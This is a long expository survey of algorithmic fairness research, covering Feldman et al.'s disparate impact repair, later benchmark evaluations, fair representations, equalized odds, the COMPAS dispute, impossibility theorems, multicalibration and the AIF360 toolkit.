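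Lipton and colleagues point out that methods which hide the protected attribute from the finished model fit Ricci better. But these methods, which look safer for employers in court, may reject an experienced woman because she has short hair. The repair avoids that problem, at least with one feature, but it does so by doing what the 1991 Act prohibits.

### The Texas Top 10% rule

Feldman and colleagues suggest avoiding the need for the protected attribute by ranking people within groups defined by something else. Their example is the Texas Top 10% rule, which admits the top tenth of every high school class in the state to the University of Texas. The rule doesn't use race, but it ranks students within their schools, and the school a student attends is correlated with race.

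Suppose one school has 90 students from group a and 10 from group b, and another has the reverse. The first school has better teaching, so most of the state's top scorers go there, and a single test-score cutoff would admit mainly members of group a. The Top 10% rule admits the top 10 students from each school. If group makes no difference to rank within a school, that is about 10 students from each group.

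This works only because the schools are segregated. If both schools were half group a and half group b, and group a did better within each, the rule would leave the gap in place. It also ignores differences in ability between schools, so a student just outside the top tenth at the stronger school may lose a place to someone less well prepared.

An employer could copy the idea by ranking applicants within, for example, the region where they trained. In Ricci, the Court objected that New Haven had acted because of the racial pattern in its exam results, so an employer that switched to regional rankings after seeing a similar pattern could face the same objection, even though its formula never mentioned race.

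## What did repair cost in accuracy, and have the results held up?

Feldman and colleagues tested their certificate and their repair on three data sets. Full repair lowered accuracy by about two percentage points on one and made the predictions worthless on another. Later studies have mostly found that the repair reduces accuracy only slightly and improves fairness only modestly.

### The 2015 experiments

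| Data set | People | Groups compared | Outcome to predict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ricci | 118 firefighters | White and non-white | A combined exam score of at least 70% |
| German Credit | 1,000 bank customers | Young and old, split at age 25 | Good or bad credit |
| Adult Income | 48,842 people in US census data | Men and women | Income above $50,000 a year |

The firefighters are the candidates from *Ricci v. DeStefano*. Feldman and colleagues treated everyone who scored at least 70% as promoted, although there were fewer vacancies than passing candidates. They split the German customers at age 25 because Kamiran and Calders had found the largest gap at that age.

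Feldman et al. made 21 versions of each data set: the original, plus ten strengths of repair, from 10% to 100%, for each of the two kinds of partial repair. Before the repair, they removed the protected attributes and every feature without a natural order. On the German and census data they then trained three classifiers: logistic regression, a support vector machine and Gaussian naive Bayes, which assumes that each feature follows a bell curve. All three gave the two outcomes equal weight in training, even if one was rare. For the firefighter data, the classifier was the 70% pass mark.

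Feldman et al. measure accuracy as *utility*, which is one minus the balanced error rate in predicting the outcome, not the group. Guessing scores 50% and a perfect classifier scores 100%. The Ricci data don't record who would have made a good captain, so the original pass marks are treated as the correct outcomes, and the unrepaired data score 100% by construction.

The reported accuracy losses leave out any loss from dropping features, because even the unrepaired data lacks them. Yurochkin and colleagues, predicting the same census outcome, reached 82.9% balanced accuracy with ordinary training, while Feldman and colleagues reached about 74% on their unrepaired data. The two teams used different models, but the features missing from Feldman's data, such as occupation, probably explain part of the difference.

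### What the certification plot showed

To test the certificate, Feldman and colleagues plotted the balanced error rate in predicting the group against the impact ratio of the classifier's decisions, for each version of the data and each classifier. No data that passed, by having an error rate above the threshold, led to an impact ratio well below 0.8. A few passing points had ratios very slightly below 0.8, probably because of errors in estimating β, the disadvantaged group's selection rate.

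Some versions failed the test even though one of the three classifiers had an acceptable ratio. In each case, another had a ratio near or below 0.8, so the test was not too strict.

This is good evidence for the certificate, but only under favourable conditions. All the classifiers predicted the outcome already in the data, and giving the two outcomes equal weight makes a classifier select a fairly large share of people. The certificate is weakest for classifiers that select very few people, like the firm that hires only members of a sailing club, and the experiment included none. Every original data set had a ratio below 0.8, so the versions that passed were almost certainly repaired ones. The plot therefore provides little evidence about unrepaired data that pass.

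The census plot also had a column of naive Bayes points where the error rate in predicting gender stayed at exactly 0.5 while the impact ratio kept rising. Feldman and colleagues explain that predictions of gender can't get worse than chance, while fairness can still improve. But by the argument of their own theorem, if a classifier selects men and women at different rates, its decisions predict gender better than chance. Apart from sampling noise, an error rate of 0.5 alongside unequal selection rates therefore means that the predictor missed some information about gender.

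### Two points or twenty-two

All three data sets failed the four-fifths rule before repair and passed it afterward. Full repair of the census data reduced the support vector machine's utility from about 74% to 72%, removing about a twelfth of its advantage over guessing. On German Credit, utility fell from about 72% to 50%, which is no better than guessing.

Sampling error can't explain the German result. The test set held about 333 people, roughly 100 of them with bad credit, so chance would typically move the utility by about 3 points, not the 22 observed. Feldman and colleagues suspect the credit decisions themselves are the cause, and note that other fairness methods also lost accuracy on these data.

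The two kinds of partial repair gave similar results. On some partly repaired data sets, the classifier selected the disadvantaged group at a higher rate than the majority, giving an impact ratio above 1. Feldman and colleagues consider these results unfair to the majority. An employer therefore can't assume that more repair is always fairer, and has to check the ratio at each repair strength.

Feldman et al. also repaired the census data for race and sex together, treating white men, white women, non-white men and non-white women as four groups. The loss in utility was close to the larger of the losses from repairing for race alone and for sex alone, rather than their sum. They attribute this partly to the size of the data set, which leaves plenty of people in each group. However, the impact ratio they report for the joint repair is an average over the three groups compared with white men.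 Ratios of 1.1, 0.9 and 0.6 would average 0.87, which is above four-fifths even though one group is far below it.

### The claim to beat earlier methods

Feldman and colleagues say that, for any level of fairness, a classifier using some partly repaired version of the German or census data is more accurate than competing methods. They compared it with Kamiran and Calders's fair naive Bayes, Kamishima and colleagues' penalised logistic regression, and the learned fair representations of Richard Zemel and colleagues, which re-encode each record to hide the person's group. There are several reasons to discount the claim.

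The figures for the competing methods all came from Zemel and colleagues' implementations. Even on unrepaired data, Feldman and colleagues' logistic regression was both fairer and more accurate than Zemel and colleagues'. Feldman and colleagues acknowledge that giving the two outcomes equal weight may explain this. Some of the apparent advantage of repair therefore comes from the classifier.

The repair was also tested on 21 versions of the data with three classifiers, or 63 combinations, while each competitor was tested at a single setting. Picking the best combination on the test data overstates the method's performance, because some will look good by luck.

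To match Zemel and colleagues, the fairness score was one minus the gap between the groups' selection rates, so a high score doesn't guarantee an acceptable impact ratio.

Results in the field were generally hard to compare across papers. *FFB* (2023), a benchmark of methods that change the training process, lists the accuracies that five papers, including Feldman and colleagues', reported for the census and German data, and these differ from paper to paper.

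### Ten random splits

Feldman and colleagues ended by calling for a systematic study of how data sets and algorithms affect repair, and three of them then carried one out. *A comparative study of fairness-enhancing interventions in machine learning* (Friedler, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2018) compared the repair with three other fairness methods and with ordinary classifiers. It used the three original data sets plus two on reoffending, which the news organisation ProPublica had collected to investigate COMPAS, a tool that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. The study ran every method on the same prepared data, with the same ten random splits into training and test sets.

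No method was both the fairest and the most accurate on every data set. Results for a single method varied widely from one train-test split to the next, which Friedler and colleagues say earlier work had not reported. The 2015 experiments used one split for each data set. The Ricci test set has about 39 firefighters, so one changed decision moves the plain accuracy by more than 2 percentage points, and a single split is weak evidence. Friedler and colleagues recommend reporting results over a moderate number of random splits.

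They also found a weakness specific to the repair. When a support vector machine was trained on repaired data, accuracy was consistently higher if race was coded as white or non-white than if the data kept several racial categories. They suggest that the repair preserves more information when every group is large. This makes sense, since the smallest group limits how many different values a repaired feature can have. Merging the smaller racial groups raises that limit but hides any difference between how, for example, black and Asian applicants fare.

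The strength setting worked as intended on the census data, trading accuracy for fairness. On the same data, all the fairness methods generally had lower impact ratios for sex than for race, and repairing for both at once gave ratios in between.

Schelter, He and colleagues (2019), in *FairPrep*, suggest that much of the variation in fairness methods' results in earlier studies came from poorly tuned classifiers. They also found that how an analyst cleans the data can change how well a fairness method works. If they are right, the methods are more stable than they looked but even harder to compare.

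### Faults in the benchmark data

Ding, Hardt and colleagues (2021) found in *Retiring Adult* that more than 300 papers on fairness had used the census data. They traced the data set to a supplement to the 1994 Current Population Survey and rebuilt it with people's actual incomes. The familiar version records only whether a person's income was above $50,000.

The $50,000 threshold was high for 1994, when the median income was $26,000. It was above the income of 76% of the population, 88% of black people and 89% of women. A classifier can therefore be right about most women by predicting that none of them earn that much. Logistic regression was 85% accurate overall but 92.7% accurate for women and 91.4% for black people. This is unusual, since models often do worse for disadvantaged groups.

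Ding and colleagues then moved the threshold between $6,000 and $70,000 and applied three fairness methods, which act before, during and after training. Achieving statistical parity reduced accuracy much more with a threshold near $25,000 than with one near $50,000. They didn't test Feldman and colleagues' repair, but its two-point loss on the census data is probably due partly to the $50,000 threshold. Balanced accuracy, which Feldman and colleagues used, stops a classifier from scoring well by always predicting low incomes, but it doesn't change which incomes count as high.

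"Retiring Adult" (Ding et al., 2021) offers a replacement for the UCI Adult data set, drawn from the American Community Survey, with five prediction tasks covering every US state from 2014 to 2018. The income task alone includes 1.66 million people. The effects of fairness methods varied greatly between states, and a model trained in one state could become more or less fair in another. The loss in accuracy measured on one national data set is therefore not a good guide to the loss a particular employer would see.

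German Credit and COMPAS also have serious faults. Cruz and Hardt (2023), in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*, refused to use either. The German records date from 1973 to 1975, and encoding errors make it impossible to recover a customer's sex. This problem undermines Friedler and colleagues' German results, which compared men and women, but not those of Feldman and colleagues, who compared age groups. It also casts doubt on Ruggieri and colleagues' finding about older women seeking credit for a used car. The COMPAS data contain biased measurements and features that reveal the outcome.

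### Comparison with separate cutoffs

Larger comparisons give a clearer idea of how the repair performs. In *A Comprehensive Empirical Study of Bias Mitigation Methods for Machine Learning Classifiers* (2022), Chen and colleagues tested 17 methods on eight tasks with seven kinds of model, repeating each combination 50 times. The table shows each method's average rank among the 17, where lower is better.

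| Method | Keeping accuracy | Statistical parity | Equal opportunity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feldman and colleagues' repair | 3 | 8 | 7 |
| Reweighing (Kamiran and Calders) | 4 | 5 | 7 |
| Learned fair representations | 14 | 2 | 3 |

The repair was one of only seven methods that significantly improved fairness in more than half of the cases. Chen and colleagues attribute its good accuracy to its preserving people's order within their group. Two of the eight tasks used German Credit, so the 2015 collapse in accuracy on that dataset was probably not typical. But reweighing achieved better parity with nearly the same accuracy, and it doesn't require an applicant's group when making a decision.

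Cruz and Hardt used equalized odds as their criterion to compare fairness methods with the simple alternative of giving each group its own cutoff on an ordinary model's scores. They trained about 11,000 models, mostly on the new census data, and found two mistakes in earlier comparisons. Researchers had compared methods built on models of different quality, as in the comparison of Feldman and colleagues' method with Zemel and colleagues', and methods that allowed different amounts of unfairness.

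Their solution is *unprocessing*, which gives each group the cutoff that makes the model most accurate, ignoring fairness. Suppose model A is 82% accurate with a large gap in error rates between groups, and model B, trained to be fair, is 79% accurate with a small gap, so it is hard to say which is better. If B reaches only 80% after unprocessing, its underlying scores are worse than A's, and A with fairer cutoffs should beat the original B. In the experiments, adjusting the cutoffs of the single most accurate model matched or beat every other method at every level of fairness, within the margin of error.

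Cruz and Hardt did not include Feldman and colleagues' repair, which does not aim at equalized odds. Still, Lipton and colleagues' proof about separate cutoffs supports the same conclusion for the impact ratio. The repair's remaining advantage is that a data owner can apply it before handing over the records, and then doesn't have to control, or even see, the model that someone else builds.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

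Simson, Fabris and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Begins with Data*, applied the repair and six other methods to 44 data sets. With different choices of protected attribute, this gave 136 scenarios and 5,440 trained models. Many of the methods changed accuracy or fairness by no more than 0.01 compared with plain logistic regression. The methods' ranking varied considerably between scenarios, and no method was consistently best.

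Simson and colleagues also trained models to predict, from the properties of a data set, how much each method would change the gap in error rates. For all seven methods, one influential property was how well the other features predict the protected attribute. Bob measures this same quantity before he certifies Alice's data, so the result supports the idea behind the certification test.

Oldfield, Xu and Kandanaarachchi (2025) report a more negative result in *Revisiting Pre-processing Group Fairness*. After the repair, the impact ratio was still 0.360 for the census data, 0.788 for COMPAS and 0.897 for German Credit, and they conclude that preserving people's order within their group isn't enough to correct entrenched disparities. But those ratios describe the recorded outcomes, which the repair leaves alone by design, so they would be the same however well it worked. Reweighing, which they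 praise for reaching exactly 1.000, does so by construction.

The same table also reports how often people have the same outcome as others with similar features, and the repair left this figure unchanged to three decimal places on all three data sets. This is harder to explain, because moving people's features should have changed their nearest neighbours. Either the repair did almost nothing in this test or the measurement used the original features.

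In *Where to Intervene?*, Angelozzi and Arcolezi (2026) tested the repair on synthetic data, meaning artificial records that imitate real ones while satisfying differential privacy. They used four data sets, three kinds of model and 20 random repetitions. The repair barely reduced the gaps between groups and sometimes made both fairness and accuracy slightly worse. They attribute this to their uniform data preparation, which did not meet the repair's requirements. That explanation seems reasonable, but the result still matters to anyone who hopes to add the repair to an existing system without redesigning the data preparation.

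The methods that did best adjusted predictions after the model had made them. One was equalized odds post-processing, and another gives borderline members of the disadvantaged group the favourable outcome. In matched comparisons, the better of these two balanced accuracy and fairness more successfully than the best pre-processing method 73% of the time. That advantage held when Angelozzi and Arcolezi tuned the adjustments on private synthetic records instead of real ones.

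Researchers are also starting to move beyond the old benchmarks. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026) tests one post-processing method in eight evaluations, using the newer census data instead of Adult, as well as data on law students, farm loans and consumer lending.

### How the successors perform

Much of the evidence for methods that repair whole records by moving the groups to a common distribution still comes from the 1994 census data. In *Towards Universal Wasserstein Barycenters through Flow Matching*, repair raised the impact ratio of a logistic regression from 0.509 to 1.013. One competing method kept the model's accuracy but worsened the ratio.

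*Wasserstein Gradient Flows for Scalable and Regularized Barycenter Computation* reports results by race. Repairing only the features raised the impact ratio from 0.613 to 0.985 and lowered accuracy from 80.8% to 79.9%. About 76% of the people in the data earn $50,000 or less, so a model that always predicts a low income is 76% accurate. The 0.9-point loss is about a fifth of the unrepaired model's gain over that baseline.

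Full repair should cost little accuracy when the groups are already similar. *A proposal of smooth interpolation to optimal transport for restoring biased data* (2025) reports that del Barrio and colleagues' group proved that fully repairing whole records adds error of at most a constant times a measure of how far apart the groups are. The bound compares the best possible classifiers before and after repair, so a real classifier can lose more or less than this.

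Whole-record repair matches the people in one data set with each other, so it provides no repair for an applicant who arrives later. The same 2025 paper proposes fitting a smooth function to the matches so that a bank could apply the repair to anyone new.

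## How did later group criteria grow out of the two papers?

Dwork and colleagues' linear program could not handle an applicant who arrived after the bank had solved it, and it needed a similarity metric that nobody had written down. Three of the five people behind it, Richard Zemel, Toniann Pitassi and Cynthia Dwork, returned to both problems with two colleagues in Toronto. *Learning Fair Representations* (Zemel, Wu et al., 2013) presented a way to learn the fair mapping from data and apply it to anyone.

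Much of the later work came from the same small circle. In a talk also called *Learning Fair Representations*, Zemel, Wu and colleagues (2023) traced the collaboration to the summer of 2010, when Zemel and Pitassi visited Dwork at Microsoft Research in Silicon Valley and met Omer Reingold and Moritz Hardt. Hardt later proposed equalized odds for machine learning, and Reingold helped invent multicalibration, which tries to combine group and individual guarantees. Few others were interested at first. When Zemel, Hardt and Solon Barocas proposed a workshop on fairness for a 2012 machine-learning conference, the workshop chair worried about attendance.

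### Learning a representation

Zemel and colleagues' method invents a small number of *prototypes*, imaginary people described by the same features as real ones. It assigns each real person to a prototype by lottery, with probability proportional to e^(−distance). This is the exponential mechanism from 2012 with imaginary stand-ins instead of real ones. The program chooses the prototypes to minimise a weighted sum of three terms:

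- *Parity.* For each prototype, take the gap between the two groups' average probabilities of landing on it, and add up the gaps.
- *Reconstruction.* Rebuild each person's features as an average of the prototypes, weighted by that person's probabilities, and add up the squared errors.
- *Accuracy.* Predict each person's outcome from the prototypes, with a larger penalty for confident mistakes.

Suppose there are two prototypes, and people in group a are assigned to the first one 70% of the time and people in group b 40% of the time. The groups then differ by 0.3 on each prototype, so the parity term is 0.3 + 0.3 = 0.6. Together, the first two terms push the program to keep all information about a person except their group.

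The program also learns how much each feature counts towards distance, separately for each group. If good grades in economics predict university success in one community and sporting achievement predicts it in another, the distances can reflect that. This only partly solves the problem of the missing metric, because the program chooses weights that improve the three terms on past data, and nobody has judged which people ought to count as alike.

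When the parity term is zero and a vendor sees only the prototype each person drew, no classifier can select the two groups at different rates. The guarantee is weaker if the vendor sees the probabilities. Suppose everyone in group a has a 50% chance of each of two prototypes, while half of group b is certain to get the first and half the second. The groups' average probabilities match, but a vendor who approves people with more than a 60% chance of the first prototype approves half of group b and nobody in group a. Zemel and colleagues passed on the probabilities when they reused a representation for a second task, predicting age in the census data. Compared with a model trained on the original features, accuracy fell by less than 7% and the gap between men and women by more than 97%.

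On the German credit data, the census data and the records of 147,473 hospital patients, the method made the gap between groups very small and kept accuracy fairly high. It also scored higher than competing methods on *consistency*, which compares each person's prediction with those of their nearest neighbours. Consistency is a weak test of individual fairness, though, because it measures nearness on the recorded features and gives a perfect score to a model that makes the same prediction for everyone.

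*The Frontiers of Fairness in Machine Learning* (2018) groups Feldman and colleagues' repair with fair representation learning, since both produce cleaned data for others to use. It warns that the benefit depends on how much of the association with the protected attribute has been removed, which is hard for an auditor to establish. Later versions of fair representation learning replaced prototypes with neural networks. In *Learning Adversarially Fair and Transferable Representations* (2018), Madras, Creager and colleagues trained the representation against an adversary, whose objective they chose to match statistical parity, equalized odds or equal opportunity. Research on these methods continues, and *PLS-based approach for fair representation learning* (2025) cites Dwork et al. (2012) alongside these successors.

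### When a perfect predictor fails

Zemel and colleagues wanted a framework that "does not force equality or quotas" when the outcome really does differ between groups, but they left this problem unsolved. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) offered such a framework in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*. They repeated Dwork et al.'s (2012) objection that parity permits careless choices in one group, and added that parity rules out even a predictor that is always right when the outcome correlates with group.

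The 1970s comparison had 100 loan applicants in each group, of whom 60 in group a and 30 in group b would repay. A perfect classifier approves exactly those 90 people. Its impact ratio is 30/60 = 0.5, so it has disparate impact under Feldman and colleagues' definition. To reach parity with the same number of loans, the bank must approve 45 people from each group, which means refusing 15 in group a who would have repaid and lending to 15 in group b who will default.

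If the bank satisfies parity by approving a share q of both groups, it is wrong about at least |0.6 − q| of group a and |q − 0.3| of group b, so the two error rates always add up to at least 0.3. *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019) proves a lower bound on the errors of every method of learning fair representations. The errors are real only if the recorded outcomes are right, which someone who believes "we're all equal" would dispute.

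Hardt and colleagues therefore compare people with the same true outcome. Under *equalized odds*, the decision D may depend on G only through Y, so the true and false positive rates must both match across groups. *Equal opportunity* requires only the true positive rates to match. Petersen and Novick had published the first criterion and Cole the second in the 1970s, but Hardt and colleagues cite neither. In their lecture *Introduction to Fairness*, Pitassi and Zemel (2019) sort criteria by whether they use the true outcomes, which parity and the impact ratio do not.

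The true outcome takes over the job of the similarity metric, which Hardt and colleagues thought would be hard to find in practice. Their method also leaves training alone and adjusts a finished score:

1. For each group, calculate the true and false positive rates at every possible cutoff. Plotted against each other, these give the group's *ROC curve*.
2. For equal opportunity, choose a true positive rate, find the cutoff in each group that achieves it, and calculate the bank's loss. Repeat to find the rate with the smallest loss.
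3. For equalized odds, look for a point that both groups can reach. If no single pair of cutoffs works, use two cutoffs in a group, approve everyone above the higher one, refuse everyone below the lower one, and draw lots for the people in between.

Suppose the bank can use its real score to approve 80% of the people who would repay in each group, but only by also approving 10% of the defaulters in group a and 20% in group b. This satisfies equal opportunity. To satisfy equalized odds without a better score for group b, the bank has to make its decisions about group a worse. A crude way is to ignore the score for a randomly chosen one in seven applicants from group a and approve each of them with probability 80%. Group a's true positive rate stays at 80%, and its false positive rate rises to 20%, the same as group b's.

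| Rule | Approved, a and b | Impact ratio | True positive rate, a and b | False positive rate, a and b | Approved who repay, a and b |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Perfect classifier | 60, 30 | 0.50 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 100%, 100% |
| Statistical parity | 45, 45 | 1.00 | 0.75, 1 | 0, 0.21 | 100%, 67% |
| Four-fifths rule, just met | 50, 40 | 0.80 | 0.83, 1 | 0, 0.14 | 100%, 75% |
| Equal opportunity, real score | 52, 38 | 0.73 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.10, 0.20 | 92%, 63% |
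| Equalized odds, real score | 56, 38 | 0.68 | 0.80, 0.80 | 0.20, 0.20 | 86%, 63% |

The first three rows assume that the bank knows who would repay. The last two rows fail the four-fifths rule, so a lender can satisfy Hardt and colleagues' criteria exactly and still have disparate impact in Feldman and colleagues' sense.

Hardt and colleagues tested the criteria on 301,536 credit scores from 2003, with race as the protected attribute. They assumed that a loan was profitable if the borrower had at least an 82% chance of not defaulting on any account. The most profitable policy set a separate cutoff for each race with no fairness constraint. A single cutoff for everyone earned 99.3% of that policy's profit, equal opportunity 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and parity 69.8%. With a single cutoff, black people who would not have defaulted had a much harder time qualifying than others, and under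 parity they had an easier time.

They also argue that equal opportunity gives lenders an incentive to improve their predictions. When a score predicts badly for a small group, a profit-seeking lender may refuse most of its members, including the reliable ones. Under equal opportunity, the lender has to approve as large a share of reliable applicants from that group as from others, so it bears the cost of its own poor predictions. It can reduce that cost by collecting better data, which the applicants can't do. This argument seems right for lenders, but an employer who used separate test cutoffs for different groups would break the 1991 ban.

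Hardt and colleagues caution that meeting their criteria does not prove fairness. They construct two situations that cannot be told apart using only outcomes, groups and scores. In one, the score uses a proxy such as the language spoken at home, which has no bearing on repayment once group is known. In the other, the score uses wealth, which determines repayment and happens to differ by race. Most people would object more to the first. To distinguish the two, an auditor has to know what the features mean, much as Dwork and colleagues had argued in 2012.

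### The COMPAS dispute

In 2016 the two kinds of criterion came into conflict in a public dispute. ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* compared the risk scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, with their arrests over the next two years. COMPAS scores run from 1 to 10, and ProPublica treated 5 and above as higher risk. "Positive" here means the unfavorable label, so a false positive is a defendant labeled higher risk who was not arrested for a new crime.

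| | Black defendants | White defendants |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Base rate: share arrested again | 51% | 39% |
| Precision: share of higher-risk labels that proved right | 63% | 59% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |

ProPublica concluded from the last two rows that the tool was biased against black defendants. Its maker, Northpointe, now part of equivant, pointed to the second row, and equivant's *Response to ProPublica* "unequivocally rejects" the finding of bias. ProPublica replied, agreeing that about 60% of higher-risk labels were correct for both races, but again pointed to the unequal errors.

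Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp, in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*, sided with Northpointe on the statistics without endorsing its product. They used the standards of educational and psychological testing, which, like Cleary's definition in the 1960s, require a given score to predict the same result in every group. Among low scorers, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants were arrested again. The figures were 53% and 56% for medium scores, and 73% and 75% for high ones. They also objected that Northpointe had designed these scales for people on probation or parole, while ProPublica studied people awaiting trial.

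*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) reports that a mistake in handling assessment dates raised the two-year recidivism rate in the data from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake changes the precision figures but has little effect on the false positive and false negative rates, so ProPublica's main finding still holds.

### Why the criteria conflict

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that the two sides were describing consequences of the same arithmetic. Let p be a group's base rate, PPV the precision, FPR the false positive rate and FNR the false negative rate. The people correctly labelled higher risk make up p × (1 − FNR) of the group. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people with a wrong higher-risk label. Dividing by the share of the group who do not reoffend gives

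FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

ProPublica's figures fit, giving false positive rates of 1.06 × 0.59 × 0.72 = 0.45 for black defendants and 0.65 × 0.69 × 0.52 = 0.23 for white defendants. If two groups have equal but imperfect precision and different base rates, their false positive and false negative rates can't both be equal. In the loan example, suppose 80% of approved applicants repay in each group and the bank approves 80% of those who would repay. It then approves 12 of the 40 defaulters in group a but only 6 of the 70 in group b, so the false positive rates are 30% and 9%.

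The identity doesn't imply that COMPAS had to make errors in this pattern. The difference in base rates alone would make the black false positive rate about 1.6 times the white one, and the actual ratio was 1.9. Much of the remaining gap arose because a cutoff of 5 caught 72% of black reoffenders but only 52% of white ones. Chouldechova considers setting different cutoffs for black and white defendants. To keep precision equal and lower the black false positive rate to the white one, the tool would have to miss about 70% of black reoffenders instead of 28%. She thinks giving up equal precision may be the better choice, at least in some cases.

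The effect of the gap in false positive rates depends on what happens to people with a higher-risk label. If the label adds 12 months to a sentence, black defendants who would not reoffend serve on average 2.6 months more than white defendants who would not. If it leads to extra help, which is the purpose of some risk tools, the same gap could favour black defendants. Chouldechova also warns that the data record arrests, not crimes. US police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015, and if they catch offenders from one group more often than offenders from another, every figure in the table could be misleading.

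Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar theorem for probability scores. They ask for three things:

- calibration within each group
- the same average score in each group among people who have the outcome
- the same average score in each group among people who do not

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the data allow perfect prediction. In the loan example, calibration means that the scores in each group add up to the number of people who would repay. If the average score is y for repayers and x for defaulters, the same in both groups, then 60y + 40x = 60 in group a and 30y + 70x = 30 in group b. The first equation makes x equal to 1.5 × (1 − y) and the second makes it about 0.43 × (1 − y), so both can be true only if y is 1 and x is 0, which is perfect prediction.

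Allowing small violations doesn't help much. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if all three conditions nearly hold, then either prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The theorems apply to human judges as well as algorithms. They don't establish which condition to give up, so a critic of almost any risk score can find a reasonable criterion that the score fails.

### Joining group and individual guarantees

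*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017), which Reingold co-wrote, keeps calibration and strengthens it. The paper uses a weather forecast to argue that unequal error rates need not be unfair. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and city B a 20% chance, and it rains on eight days in A and two in B. The forecasts were excellent, yet on the days that turned out sunny, A had been given a much higher chance of rain than B, because nobody could have known in advance which days would be sunny.

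Ordinary calibration is too weak, however, because giving everyone in group b a score of 30% satisfies it if 30% of the group would repay. *Multicalibration* requires calibration in each of a large collection of overlapping subgroups, such as every subgroup that a short list of conditions can define. Suppose 24 of the 40 people in group b who have held a job for five years would repay, as would 6 of the other 60. If the collection includes those 40 people as a subgroup, a score of 30% for everyone fails because 60% of them would repay.

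The learning algorithm starts with rough predictions and looks for a subgroup in which people with the same score have an average outcome noticeably different from that score. It moves their predictions towards that average and repeats until it finds no more violations. Here it would raise the long-serving employees to 60% and then lower the rest to 10%. Each substantial correction makes the predictions more accurate as well as fairer, unlike the corrections that parity requires.

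Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that a multicalibrated predictor can have an expected squared error within 6α of the best predictor in any chosen class, where α is the permitted calibration error. This guarantee is weak unless α is small. At α = 0.05 the allowance is 0.3, while guessing 50% for everyone never has a squared error above 0.25 by this measure. The number of people needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of subgroups, but the time needed to search the subgroups grows much faster unless they have some special structure.

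Multicalibration is connected to individual fairness because the true probabilities define a metric, in which the distance between two people is the difference between their chances of repaying. A bank that knew those chances exactly could treat similar people similarly. Multicalibration approximates this for subgroups that an algorithm can find, and it inspired Kim, Reingold and Rothblum's metric multifairness, which does the same for other metrics. Multicalibration does not protect someone whose merits do not appear in the data, or a group whose lower salaries result from past discrimination. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues accept that an adjustment such as equalized odds may be appropriate in those cases.

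Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Outcome Indistinguishability*, ask when a prediction such as "70% likely to repay" deserves belief, given that each person either repays or doesn't. Their answer is a test. An auditor receives files on past applicants, either with the real outcomes or with outcomes drawn at random from the bank's predictions. The predictor passes if no auditor in a chosen class can tell the difference, meaning that the auditor's chance of answering "real" changes by at most ε. The test has four levels, depending on what else the auditor gets:

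| Auditor's access | What it takes to pass |
| --- | --- |
| Files and outcomes only | Accurate averages in every subgroup (*multiaccuracy*) |
| The prediction for each person in the files as well | Multicalibration |
| Answers from the model about anyone the auditor chooses | Stricter than multicalibration |
| The model's code | At least as strict as the level above |

The equivalence in the first two rows holds for subgroups that match the auditors' abilities. At the second level, a predictor needs to be only about 1/ε² times as large as the auditors' programs, but at the third, Dwork, Kim and colleagues give a construction whose size is exponential in 1/ε². They prove, under standard assumptions about computation, that no construction can keep the size polynomial at the top two levels.

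That difficulty is also a reason to give auditors more access. If auditors could learn as much from a list of past predictions as from the model itself, passing the third level would be as easy as passing the second. Dwork, Kim and colleagues conclude that auditors should at least be able to query the algorithms behind the risk scores that United States courts use. In Feldman and colleagues' paper, Bob certifies Alice's data without any access to her algorithm, which is less access than any of these auditors have.

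## What did fairness toolkits take from the two papers?

In 2017 and 2018, companies and university researchers began publishing free software, usually called fairness toolkits, for measuring and reducing unfairness in classifiers. Three of the four toolkits described below can calculate Feldman and colleagues' impact ratio, and IBM's also includes their repair method. All four can measure statistical parity in some form, although Dwork and colleagues thought parity inadequate by itself. None checks the Lipschitz condition.

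### AI Fairness 360

IBM released AI Fairness 360 (AIF360) in 2018. Bellamy, Dey and colleagues (2018), in *AI Fairness 360*, describe 71 measures of bias and nine methods for reducing it. Four of these come straight from the work of Feldman, Dwork and their co-authors:

- The *disparate impact* measure is the impact ratio.
- The *disparate impact remover* is Feldman and colleagues' repair.
- *Learning fair representations* is the prototype method that Zemel and Dwork published with colleagues in 2013.
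- The *consistency* score, also from the 2013 paper, compares each person's outcome with those of their nearest neighbours.

The software defines the impact ratio slightly differently from Feldman and colleagues. The user has to name a "privileged" group, meaning one with a historical advantage, and the software puts that group's selection rate in the denominator, where they usually put the majority's.

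Every method in AIF360 takes in a data set and returns a new one. Users can therefore measure bias in the original records, the altered records or a model's predictions, and can easily choose the wrong one. Bellamy and colleagues left the remover and the fair representations out of a chart of impact ratios before and after pre-processing, because neither method changes the recorded outcomes. In 2025, Oldfield and colleagues compared the ratios before and after the remover's repair and concluded that it had failed.

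Bellamy and colleagues tested the nine methods on the census, German credit and COMPAS data with 25 random splits. Reweighing improved fairness on the census data with little loss of accuracy. Giving borderline members of the disadvantaged group the favourable outcome greatly improved fairness but significantly reduced accuracy. The remover needed its own data preparation, so its results aren't directly comparable with most of the others.

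### One call of the disparate impact remover

The remover has two settings, according to AIF360's documentation. `repair_level` runs from 0.0 (no change) to 1.0 (full repair), and `sensitive_attribute` names a single protected attribute. The manual for the R version, AIF360's *disparate_impact_remover* (2020), has a short example using the census data:

1. Load the data. Each record holds a person's features, income category and protected attributes.
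2. Create a remover with `repair_level = 1.0` and `sensitive_attribute = "race"`.
3. Call `fit_transform` on the data. The software repairs the features for race.
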